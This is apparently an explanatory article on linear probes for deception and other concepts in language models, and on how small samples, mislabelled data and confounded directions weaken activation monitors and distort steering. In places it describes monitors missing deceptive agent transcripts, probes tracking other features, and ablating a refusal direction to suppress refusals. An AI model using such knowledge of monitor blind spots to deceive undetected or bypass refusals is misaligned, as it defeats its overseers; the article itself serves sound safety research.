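# How Imperfect Probe Accuracy Distorts Activation Monitors and Steering

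## What are probes and concept directions, and in what ways can they be wrong?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal state to find out whether a concept is present. In a large language model, the concept might be whether a statement is true, the sentiment of a review, or whether a user is being deceived. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its internal state anyway, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) lists live monitoring for misuse among their current uses. A probe also yields a direction in the model's internal space, and engineers can change the model's behaviour by pushing its internal state along that direction. Monitoring and steering therefore both rely on a classifier that is sometimes wrong, and the harm depends on the kind of mistake.

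### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, called the activation, h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the activation as the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the output of every block up to that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small Meta model used in many probing studies, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

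Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of image classifiers, without changing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, so the classes became easier for a linear classifier to separate in later layers.

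For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe comes down to one learned vector w and an offset b:

score = w·h + b

The inner product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in w and adds the results. To build a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on them, records h at a chosen layer and token, and fits w to the labels. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes one well-known deception probe, which uses logistic regression on the activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and scores every token of the model's response. Most probes in this field are linear, including all eight of the earlier truth, lie and deception probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

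### Three ways to find the direction

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and picks the w and b that make the training labels most probable. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, some w will often separate the two classes perfectly. Doubling that w then always improves the fit, and the procedure never settles. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, therefore add a penalty on the squared length of w, tune its strength on held-out data, and rescale the resulting vector to length one.

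The mean difference needs no fitting at all. With μ₁ the average activation of the examples that have the concept and μ₀ the average of those that lack it, the direction is

d = μ₁ − μ₀.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a hypothetical to argue for the mean difference over logistic regression. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, because the tilt avoids interference from the unrelated feature, while the mean difference still points along the truth direction.

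The discriminant direction makes such a tilt on purpose:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance within each class, a table of how the activations vary around their class average. Take two coordinates on which the class averages differ by 1 each, with a within-class variance of 1 on the first and 9 on the second. The mean difference is (1, 1). The discriminant is (1, 1/9), since it plays down the noisy coordinate, and it raises the separation s between the classes (the distance between their means in units of within-class spread) from 0.63 to 1.05. If both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same Σ, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression aims at the same direction. The catch is that Σ has no inverse when the examples are fewer than the dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker get round this by adding a constant k to its diagonal, (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which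 approaches the mean difference as k grows. With equal spread in every direction the two coincide from the start, as *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out.

On real activations, probes trained by different methods can all be accurate and still have very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and probed for which side the model would obey. At its best layer, each method predicted this well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the discriminant. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its average absolute value across layers was 0.02 between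 the mean difference and the discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the discriminant.

### One vector for reading and for steering

To read a concept, an operator computes w·h and compares it with a threshold t. A probe with a threshold is a monitor, which raises a flag when w·h exceeds t.

Steering changes the activation while the model runs. With w scaled to length one and a strength a, the usual form replaces h with

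h + a·w.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, do this at every layer and token, with the same concept vectors that they use for detection. Ablation removes the direction instead, replacing h with

h − (w·h)w,

so that nothing of the activation remains along w. The best-known demonstration concerns refusal. *Don't Ask* (2026) recounts the 2024 finding that removing a single direction suppresses a model's refusals and that adding it induces them.

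Adding a·w raises the probe's score by exactly a. This would be true even if w were a random vector, so the increase is not evidence that steering has changed the model's behaviour. A direction that detects a concept well also won't necessarily steer it well. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for changing it.

### True positives, false positives and AUROC

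At a given threshold, a monitor's true-positive rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score above positives. The AUROC also equals the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, and false-positive rates below 2% get only a fiftieth of the weight in the average.

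A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, replayed transcripts of Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for falsification. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

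### Measurement error and reliability

Statisticians in medicine and biology have long worked with imperfect instruments, and their basic model carries over to probe scores:

W = X + U.

X is the true value, W is the observed score (a number, unlike the vector w), and U is the error. In the classical version, U averages zero and is independent of X and of any outcome Y that the researcher wants to relate to X. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* gives the example of weighing a person repeatedly on one scale, where each reading is a little high or a little low.

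Reliability is the share of the score's variance that comes from the true value:

λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)).

*Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio λ, the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances, to describe how much classical error shrinks an estimated slope. If the true variance is 4 and the error variance is 1, λ = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

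Systematic error follows W = ψ + θX + U, where the constant shift ψ is not 0 or the scale factor θ is not 1. A miscalibrated blood glucose monitor would have this kind of error. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) explains that the average of many repeated measurements approaches X under classical error but not under systematic error, and that the repeats cannot be used to estimate ψ or θ.

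Error is differential when it depends on the outcome. Suppose a researcher asks whether deceptive answers draw more complaints from users, and the probe's score rises with a curt tone. Curt answers draw complaints whether or not they are deceptive, so the error in the score is correlated with the complaints. The resulting bias can push the estimate up or down.

The classical model fits probes imperfectly. It assumes that the error doesn't depend on X, which suits a continuous score better than a flag. If an answer is truly deceptive, a flag can err only by missing it, so the flag's error depends on X. The classical model also assumes that there is an X to measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats it as an open empirical question whether AI models have any consistent internal mechanism that is active whenever they deceive. If they don't, X is only the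 label that a competent judge would give.

### Four sources of error

*Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes random error, which shrinks as a study grows, from systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large study. For probes, this distinction also depends on whether the growing sample is the examples used for training or the readings taken afterwards.

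| Error | Random or systematic | Does a larger sample cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Random | Yes, more training examples |
| Wrong training labels | Random if haphazard, systematic if patterned | Only if haphazard |
| A direction that tracks something else | Systematic | No |
| Noise in the score at run time | Mostly random | More readings help, more training examples do not |

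**Too few training examples.** A different sample of training texts would have given a different w. Gao and colleagues measured this by refitting probes 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the training data. For logistic probes with an untuned penalty, the typical cosine similarity between two refits was about 0.81. The error varies randomly from fit to fit, but once the researcher freezes the probe, the same error in direction affects every score, so averaging over more traffic doesn't remove it.

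**Wrong training labels.** Labels come from human judges, other models or the design of the experiment, and whether a label is wrong depends on what the probe is meant to detect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) labels arguments by whether the model classifies them as valid, because it studies the model's own judgments. For a probe of actual validity, those labels would be wrong wherever the model misclassified an argument. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the text, the errors move the two class averages closer together but don't change the direction between them, so training on more examples can still recover it. More examples don't help if a judge marks every evasive answer as deceptive, because they only give a more precise estimate of a direction that mixes evasion with deception.

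**A direction can track something other than the intended concept, even when every label is correct.** In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn to detect either. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals. On the rival trials, its AUROC for detecting the truth was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu ran no comparison at equal size, but more ally trials could not have separated the true bit from the answer the game calls for. A probe's score may also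 partly reflect how the experimenter phrased the prompt, according to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026).

**Noise in the score at run time.** Even a perfect direction gives noisy scores. Topic and wording move the activation along w, so two equally honest answers get different scores. Rounding in the hardware adds a little more noise. Khatri trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam and reran them with different batch sizes and number formats, which change the rounding. On identical prompts, only 0.076% of verdicts flipped, with no consistent bias toward either verdict. When the model was generating text, rounding sometimes changed its choice of word, and where the two runs' texts had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts flipped. Rounding is about as close to classical error as a probe gets, but it is negligible, and the variation that comes from the text is much larger.

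### The running example

We can quantify these errors in a simple artificial case, a "deception" probe on activations of 4,096 dimensions. The honest and the deceptive activations each form a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres of the clouds are a distance s = 6 apart. Because the spread is equal, all three methods estimate the same true direction.

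A probe with exactly that direction works very well, with an AUROC of 0.99999. With the threshold halfway between the centres, it flags 99.87% of deceptive cases and 0.13% of honest ones. Finding the direction is harder, because a typical activation lies about 64 units (the square root of 4,096) from the centre of its own cloud, over ten times the distance between the centres.

In this example, the reliability λ depends on the share of deceptive cases in the sample. Let X be the centre of an activation's class, measured along w, and U the spread around it. If half the cases are deceptive, X has variance 9 and λ is 0.90. If one case in a hundred is deceptive, the variance of X falls to 0.36 and λ to 0.26, although the probe has not changed.

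The example is simpler than real activations. Equal spread would make the mean difference and the discriminant parallel, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues found them nearly at right angles (though estimation error probably accounts for part of that). The tails of real score distributions also differ from those of bell curves. Two equal bell curves with the AUROC of 0.979 from *AgentDecept* would catch about 79% of positives at a 2% false-positive rate and 71% at 1%, while the real probe caught 56.8% and 18.9%. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark counts false alarms by turn and detections by transcript, but anyone who needs a real monitor's detection rate at a strict threshold will have to measure it.

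## How does error in a probe score weaken the relationships measured with it?

Researchers often use probes to study relationships, such as whether deceptive answers draw more complaints or whether a new round of training has made a model more deceptive. If they treat the probe's score or flag as the truth, its errors can shrink the measured relationship to a fraction of its true size, even when the probe's accuracy looks high. Under some conditions, the errors instead inflate the relationship or make one appear where none exists.

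### Deriving the attenuation

Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line with the true value,

Y = α + βX + ε,

where β is the true slope and ε is everything else that affects Y. The researcher can't see X, and regresses Y on the score W = X + U. The least-squares slope is

slope = cov(W, Y) / var(W).

Under classical error, U is independent of both X and ε. It therefore adds nothing to the numerator, which stays at cov(X, Y) = β·var(X). It does add to the denominator, which becomes var(X) + var(U). So

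slope = β · var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ.

With λ = 0.8 and a true slope of 2, the estimated slope is 1.6. On a graph, the error spreads the points horizontally but not vertically, which flattens the best-fitting line.

The attenuation depends on the sample because λ does. In the running example, regressing complaints on the probe's raw score would give 90% of the true slope in a balanced test set and 26% in live traffic where 1% of answers are deceptive, even though the probe and the true relationship are the same in both.

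Correlations shrink less, because the formula for a correlation divides by the standard deviation of W rather than its variance. They are multiplied by √λ, which is 0.51 in the running example's live traffic. If the outcome is noisy too, with reliability λ_Y, the factor is √(λ·λ_Y), so two measurements with reliabilities of 0.5 turn a true correlation of 0.6 into 0.3. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation between two language-model measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In its peer-review task, one measurement had a reliability of 0.66, which would shrink a correlation by about a fifth even if the other were perfect.

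Noise in the outcome alone makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it. If we add to Y an error V that is independent of X, then cov(X, Y + V) = cov(X, Y). Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, therefore advise economists that ordinary regression is good enough for relating noisy estimates of teachers' effectiveness to the teachers' characteristics. Comparing average raw probe scores between two versions of a model is also unbiased, as long as the error is classical in both.

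A bigger sample doesn't reduce the bias caused by noise in the predictor, because λ doesn't depend on the sample size n. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) shows that the variance of the estimated slope does fall in proportion to 1/n, so a large study gives a narrow confidence interval around a biased estimate.

### Attenuation in machine-learning models

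This algebra applies to any noisy measurement, but most of the experimental evidence comes from fields that don't study activations, mainly astronomy, communication research, psychology and epidemiology. The size of these effects for real probes is mostly unknown.

In Ting's field, astronomy, models that infer the properties of stars from their spectra underestimate high values and overestimate low ones. To show that input noise is enough to cause this, Ting simulated 10,000 points with a true slope of 2, perfect labels and inputs spread evenly from −5 to 5, then added noise to the inputs. When the spread of the true inputs was ten times the noise, predictions rose by 0.99 for every unit of true value. When the spread and the noise were equal, predictions rose by 0.5, as the formula predicts.

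More flexible models behave the same way. In a follow-up, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2026) trained a small neural network with over 4,000 parameters on the same kind of data. At signal-to-noise ratios of 0.3, 1 and 3, the slope of its predictions against the true values was about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, on the same curve as linear regression. Penalising large weights, the usual way to reduce overfitting, made no difference at any strength Ting tried.

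If future inputs are as noisy as the training inputs, the flatter line still predicts with the smallest squared error, because an extreme reading is probably extreme partly by chance. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) traces the compression of predictions to this minimising of squared error. Problems arise when somebody treats the slope as the effect of X, or uses the compressed predictions in a further analysis as though they were true values.

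### What happens with flags

A flag's error depends on the true label, so λ no longer gives the attenuation. One factor replaces it when the flag is the outcome, and another when the flag is a predictor. Both factors assume that the flag's error rates don't depend on the other variable in the analysis.

Take the outcome first. If a share π of a group's answers is deceptive, the share flagged is

TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·π,

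where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When we subtract one group from another, the first term cancels, so the difference shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR. A monitor that catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 5% of honest ones has a factor of 0.85. If an old model deceives in 1% of answers and a new one in 3%, the monitor flags 5.85% and 7.55%, and the gap of 2 points becomes 1.7.

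The ratio between the two models is distorted much more. A threefold increase looks like a 1.3-fold one, because false positives add to both rates. Without false positives, ratios would stay accurate however many cases the monitor missed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They had AI judges check 21,708 model responses for framing that favours the Chinese government's narrative. On a sample of 200 that human experts also labelled, the main judge caught only 44% of the cases but made just 3 false positives. The researchers reason that the 44% detection rate cancels when they compare groups, and that odds ratios also stay accurate if the framing is rare.

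The argument holds only if the false-positive rate is small compared with the rates under study. Three false positives among the roughly 159 negatives in that sample give a rate of 1.9%, while the judge flagged only 1.6% of non-Chinese models' responses to English prompts. Three errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but false positives could make up much of that 1.6%, so ratios that use it as the baseline are uncertain.

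As a predictor, a flag splits the answers into two groups, and the researcher compares their average outcomes. Some of the flagged answers are honest and some of the unflagged ones are deceptive, so the contrast between the groups is weaker than the contrast between truth and deception. Let PPV be the share of flags that are right and NPV the share of non-flags that are right. The flagged group contains a share PPV of deceptive answers and the unflagged group a share 1 − NPV, which gives

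slope = β · (PPV − (1 − NPV)) = β · (PPV + NPV − 1).

If the same monitor is applied to 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, it flags 90 of those and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. PPV is 90/585, or 0.154, and NPV is 9,405/9,415, or 0.999, so the factor is 0.15. If deception raised the complaint rate by 20 percentage points, the rate would be only about 3 points higher for flagged answers than for unflagged ones.

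| Share of answers that are deceptive | Factor when the flag is the outcome | Factor when the flag is the predictor | Factor for a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The factor for a correlation is the square root of the product of the other two factors. At low prevalence, most of the weakening comes from the false-positive rate, because false positives from 5% of a very large honest majority outnumber the real cases.

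Thresholding the score can also help. In the running example, at 1% prevalence, the raw score keeps 26% of the true slope, while a flag set halfway between the two classes keeps 88%. The concept in this example has only two values, so all variation within a class is noise, and the threshold discards nearly all of it. For a concept that comes in degrees, a threshold would also discard real differences.

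### When error creates a relationship

Everything so far assumes that the error has nothing to do with the outcome. If we drop that assumption, but still let U be independent of X, the covariance gains a term and the slope becomes

slope = λβ + cov(U, ε) / var(W).

The second term doesn't contain β, so it can produce a measured effect when the true effect is zero, or reverse the sign of a real one.

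Suppose the deception probe from the earlier example of differential error, which reacts to a curt tone, scores 10,000 answers. None are deceptive, and 2,000 are curt. Users complain about 10% of the curt answers and 2% of the others. The probe flags 20% of the curt answers and 1% of the others, which makes 480 flags, all of them false. The complaint rate is 8.7% among flagged answers and 3.3% among the rest, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that deception more than doubles complaints.

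TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, examined Perspective, a widely used text classifier from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw that detects toxic comments, on 448,000 comments that people had also labelled. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was somewhat more likely to call a harmless comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity (the correlation was only 0.12). When the researchers used Perspective's labels to study what predicts toxicity, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. That relationship disappeared when they used the human labels.

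The true slopes are unknown in real data, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set the slopes themselves. When they used a classifier's output as a predictor and its errors were unrelated to the outcome, a classifier with 72% accuracy gave a slope much too close to zero. They then made the errors depend on the outcome, with a correlation of −0.17 between the classifier's output and the part of the outcome that the true predictors left unexplained. This classifier was slightly more accurate, at 74%, but the estimated slope had the wrong sign. When they used the classifier's output as the outcome of a logistic regression, random errors biased the result, and errors correlated with a predictor biased it dramatically.

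Researchers who use classifiers rarely account for misclassification. The same team reviewed 48 studies published from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. While 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, only 19% stated that misclassification might introduce error into their results, and only one study corrected for it. Reporting accuracy is not enough, because the two simulated classifiers had nearly the same accuracy but very different biases.

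There is some direct evidence that a probe's score can respond to a feature it isn't meant to measure. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) trained probes to read the quality of service from restaurant reviews in which good service usually went with good food. For Qwen probes that read service about equally accurately, rewriting only the sentence about food moved the service score 54% to 83% of the way to the opposite class. Anyone who used such a score in a regression to test whether good service brings customers back would partly be measuring the effect of the food. The paper didn't run that regression, so it shows how the bias can arise but not how large it would be.

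Probe error can also create an apparent relationship between two concepts when probes score both from the same activations. For example, an odd phrasing can raise both scores at once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* guards against this by taking its two measurements from separate sets of documents.

### Controlling for a noisy probe

Even purely classical error in a probe score can exaggerate another variable's effect when the score is used as a control. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether long answers draw more complaints. Deceptive answers tend to be longer and also draw more complaints, so the researcher adds a deception probe's score to the regression to control for deception. Because the score is noisy, it controls for deception only partly, and the estimated effect of length includes some of deception's effect.

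Let length have no effect of its own, let β be the true effect of deception, and let ρ be the correlation between length and deception (all three variables with variance one before any measurement error). The regression then gives length the coefficient

βρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²).

The spurious coefficient is zero with a perfect probe and βρ with a useless one, the same as with no control. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a probe with a reliability of 0.8 leaves a spurious coefficient of 0.125, a quarter of the original confounding. At the running example's live-traffic reliability of 0.26, the coefficient is 0.40, so the control removes only a fifth of the confounding.

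Controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can leave a spurious correlation in place. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation between sales and deaths. But when the simulation controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a significant correlation remained in 92% of 10,000 runs.

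Larger samples make such false findings more common, because the spurious coefficient stays the same while the uncertainty around it shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false-positive rates for a significance test with an intended rate of 5%. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the rate was 7% with 30 observations and 25% with 30,000, although the calculation for the larger sample assumed much weaker correlations. Probes can score millions of answers with little compute, so analyses that use probe scores as controls will often have false-positive rates near the higher figure.

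Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false findings were most frequent at moderate reliability, which would mean that a somewhat better probe could produce more of them. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* derives the result again without forcing the predictor and the control to be equally reliable, and finds that this kind of pattern is an artefact. The formula above supports the correction because, with a perfectly measured predictor, the spurious coefficient falls steadily as λ rises.

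If length has its own effect, the leftover confounding raises or lowers the estimate of that effect. Simulations in *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* overestimated the effect of interest when the two predictors were positively correlated and affected the outcome in the same direction, or were negatively correlated and affected it in opposite directions. When the predictor of interest is also noisy, ordinary attenuation counteracts this overestimation, and Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, found both overestimates and underestimates in three studies of cardiovascular risk. So a researcher can't defend a result by saying that noise could only have weakened it, unless the analysis has a single predictor and the noise is unrelated to the outcome.

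### Why calibrated predictions behave differently

Attenuation disappears if the researcher uses the right kind of prediction as the predictor. To calibrate a score, replace it with the average true value among cases that have that score, P = E[X | W]. When this average follows a straight line, it is

P = m + λ(W − m),

where m is the overall mean. Calibration pulls every score towards the mean by the factor λ. Since the slope on W was λβ, the slope on P is λβ/λ = β.

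P still contains what statisticians call Berkson error. The true value varies around the measurement, so X = P + U with U independent of P, whereas in classical error the measurement varies around the true value. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that assigned the area average to people who had no reading of their own. If the area averages are exact and exposure varies equally within each area, the slope is unbiased, even though almost everyone's assigned value is wrong.

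Regression calibration works when the leftover error is unrelated to the outcome once X is known, and uncorrelated with the other predictors in the regression (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022, *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*). Because of the second condition, a single calibration can't serve every regression. The paper gives an example in which potassium intake was calibrated using, among other things, whether people took dietary supplements. A 20% higher intake went with 0.76 times the odds of high blood pressure when the final regression also included supplement use, but with 0.90 times the odds, no longer statistically significant, when it didn't. A deception probability calibrated on all answers together could likewise mislead in a regression that also includes answer length. Researchers also can't assume that a probe's stated probabilities are calibrated to begin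 with. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, its probabilities will be far too high in traffic where deception is rare.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues set Berkson error aside because a classifier with such errors would produce predictions that vary less than the true values, which they found hard to imagine. Setting it aside is reasonable for the yes-or-no labels in their simulations, but calibrated probabilities from an imperfect probe always vary less than the true values.

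The advantage reverses when the probe measures the outcome. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), a paper on poverty maps made from satellite images, models a prediction as k times the true value plus a constant, with k below 1. It proves that any treatment effect estimated from such predictions is k times the true effect. For the straight-line calibration above, k equals λ. If λ is 0.8 and a change in training raises the true value by 10 units, the raw score rises by 10 on average and the calibrated prediction by 8.

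## How far do small samples and wrong labels push a direction from the true one?

A concept direction estimated from 100 examples of each class can be more than 50 degrees from the direction that unlimited examples would give, even when the probe has an AUROC of 0.99. Wrong labels widen the angle further.

### The angle between the estimate and the truth

The mean difference is the easiest direction to analyse. Let Δ be the true difference between the class centres, σ the standard deviation of each class's activations in every dimension, d the number of dimensions and n the number of training examples per class. The average of n activations differs from its class centre by a random error with variance σ²/n in each dimension. Subtracting one class average from the other adds the two variances, so the estimate is Δ + e, where the error e has variance 2σ²/n in each dimension and a squared length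 of about 2dσ²/n.

Only one of the d dimensions runs along Δ, so nearly all of e is at right angles to it. Δ and e are then the short sides of a right-angled triangle and the estimate is the long side, which gives the angle θ between the estimate and Δ:

cos²θ ≈ |Δ|² / (|Δ|² + 2dσ²/n).

In the running example, the squared length of the true difference, |Δ|², is 36. With 100 examples per class, the squared length of the error is 2 × 4,096/100, or about 82, so the error is longer than the true difference. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.55, which is an angle of 56 degrees. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine rises to 0.90 and the angle falls to 26 degrees.

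This does not show in the training examples. Along the direction estimated from 100 examples per class, the averages of the two training classes are 10.9 apart (the square root of 36 + 82), while those of new examples are 3.3 apart. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated classes whose centres were 0.5 or 3 standard deviations apart, in 2,048 dimensions with 256 examples per class. The raw estimates of these distances were 4.03 and 5.00. Subtracting the expected squared error, 2dσ²/n, from the squared distances brought the estimates to 0.44 and 2.99.

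Researchers can't measure θ directly because they don't know the true direction, but they can split the data in half and compare the directions estimated from each half. Each estimate is off by θ in its own random direction, so the expected cosine between them is cos²θ, where n in the formula for θ is now the number of examples per class in each half. This expression has the same form as the reliability λ, and Varshney presents it as the vector version of the classical correction for attenuation.

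Varshney also checked the formula on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful requests and 256 ordinary instructions. At six layers, the directions from the two halves of the sample had cosine similarities of 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.0008 of the formula's predictions. By the same formula, the direction from the full sample is 3 to 6 degrees from the one that unlimited prompts of the same kind would give. Prompts with a different wording might have a different true direction.

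The halves must not overlap, because estimates that share examples also share errors. Two mean differences that each use a random 80% of the same data would have a cosine of about 0.80 even if the two classes were identical. The refits by Gao and colleagues each kept 80% of the data, and their typical cosine was only slightly higher, at 0.81. Logistic probes may not behave like mean differences, but 0.81 is weak evidence that those directions were stable.

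### Why real activations can do better

The running example has equal noise in each of its 4,096 dimensions. If the noise is uneven, the term dσ² becomes the variance within a class, summed over all dimensions. If nearly all of that variance lies in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the sum is 100 instead of 4,096, and 100 examples per class give a cosine of 0.97 instead of 0.55.

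Real activations vary mostly in few dimensions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that Llama-3.3-70B's 8,192-dimensional activations have fewer than 100 effective dimensions on their truth and honesty datasets.

For a given number of examples, the angle depends on the ratio of |Δ|² to the total variance, which is 36/d in the running example. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports measured ratios of about 100/d to 1,000/d. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the formula gives cosines of 0.74 to 0.96 for these ratios. The ratios in Varshney's experiment were higher still, so ten examples per class would give cosines of 0.88 to 0.96. But Varshney took the harmful and the ordinary prompts from different datasets, so differences of topic and style probably account for some of the distance between the two classes,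 and a subtler concept would need more examples.

Matched pairs also help. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed mean differences in Llama 2-7B-Chat's activations for 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each pair combined one question with two opposite answers, so whatever the question contributed to both activations cancelled out. Braun compared the directions from small random subsets with a reference direction from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, although some converged much more slowly.

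These cosines are slightly too high because the 500 pairs included each subset. Using the angle formula to account for the overlap, we estimate that measured cosines of 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to cosines of about 0.87 and 0.93 with the true direction.

### What a high AUROC hides

The effect of the angle on a probe's accuracy is easy to work out when the spread is equal in all directions. Consider the scores along a vector of length one at an angle θ to Δ. The class averages are now |Δ|cosθ apart instead of |Δ|, while the spread is still σ, so the separation falls from s to s·cosθ. If we subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one, the result follows a bell curve with mean s·cosθ and variance 2, in units of the spread. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

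AUROC = Φ(s·cosθ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Training examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | AUROC | Deceptive cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 78° | 0.81 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 56° | 0.990 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 26° | 0.99994 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 9° | 0.99999 | 99.98% |

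The table applies both formulas to the running example. Since s is 6, even a direction 60 degrees off would have an AUROC of 0.98. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 cuts the angle by more than half but adds less than 0.01 to the AUROC. The detection rate at a strict threshold improves more, but it also levels off long before the direction is exact. Steering with the same vector adds the whole vector, including its error, to the activation.

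When the spread is unequal, the formula still holds if we replace cosθ with a weighted cosine,

c = (w·Σw\*) / √((w·Σw)(w\*·Σw\*)),

where w\* is the discriminant direction and Σ the within-class covariance. Directions in which the activations vary a lot count for more. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive this relation and report that the best possible separation was above 20 on every language-model task they tested. With s = 20, a probe whose weighted cosine is only 0.15, equivalent to an angle of 81 degrees, would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

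Estimates of the separation s can be too high when there are thousands of dimensions and few examples. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) used a method that removes this inflation. Across six open-weight models, they still found separations of about 8 to 40 for texts with explicit demographic markers. They conclude that an AUROC near 1 gives little more than a loose lower bound on the separation. Such an AUROC constrains the angle just as loosely.

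The ordinary cosine can also be low for two probes that give nearly the same scores, because they may differ greatly along dimensions in which the activations barely vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested how well the similarity between a probe and one trained on the target data predicts the probe's AUROC on that data. On general language benchmarks, the ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variation in AUROC, while a weighted cosine (using the total covariance instead of the within-class one) explained 94%. So a low ordinary cosine between two probes doesn't prove that either is a bad detector.

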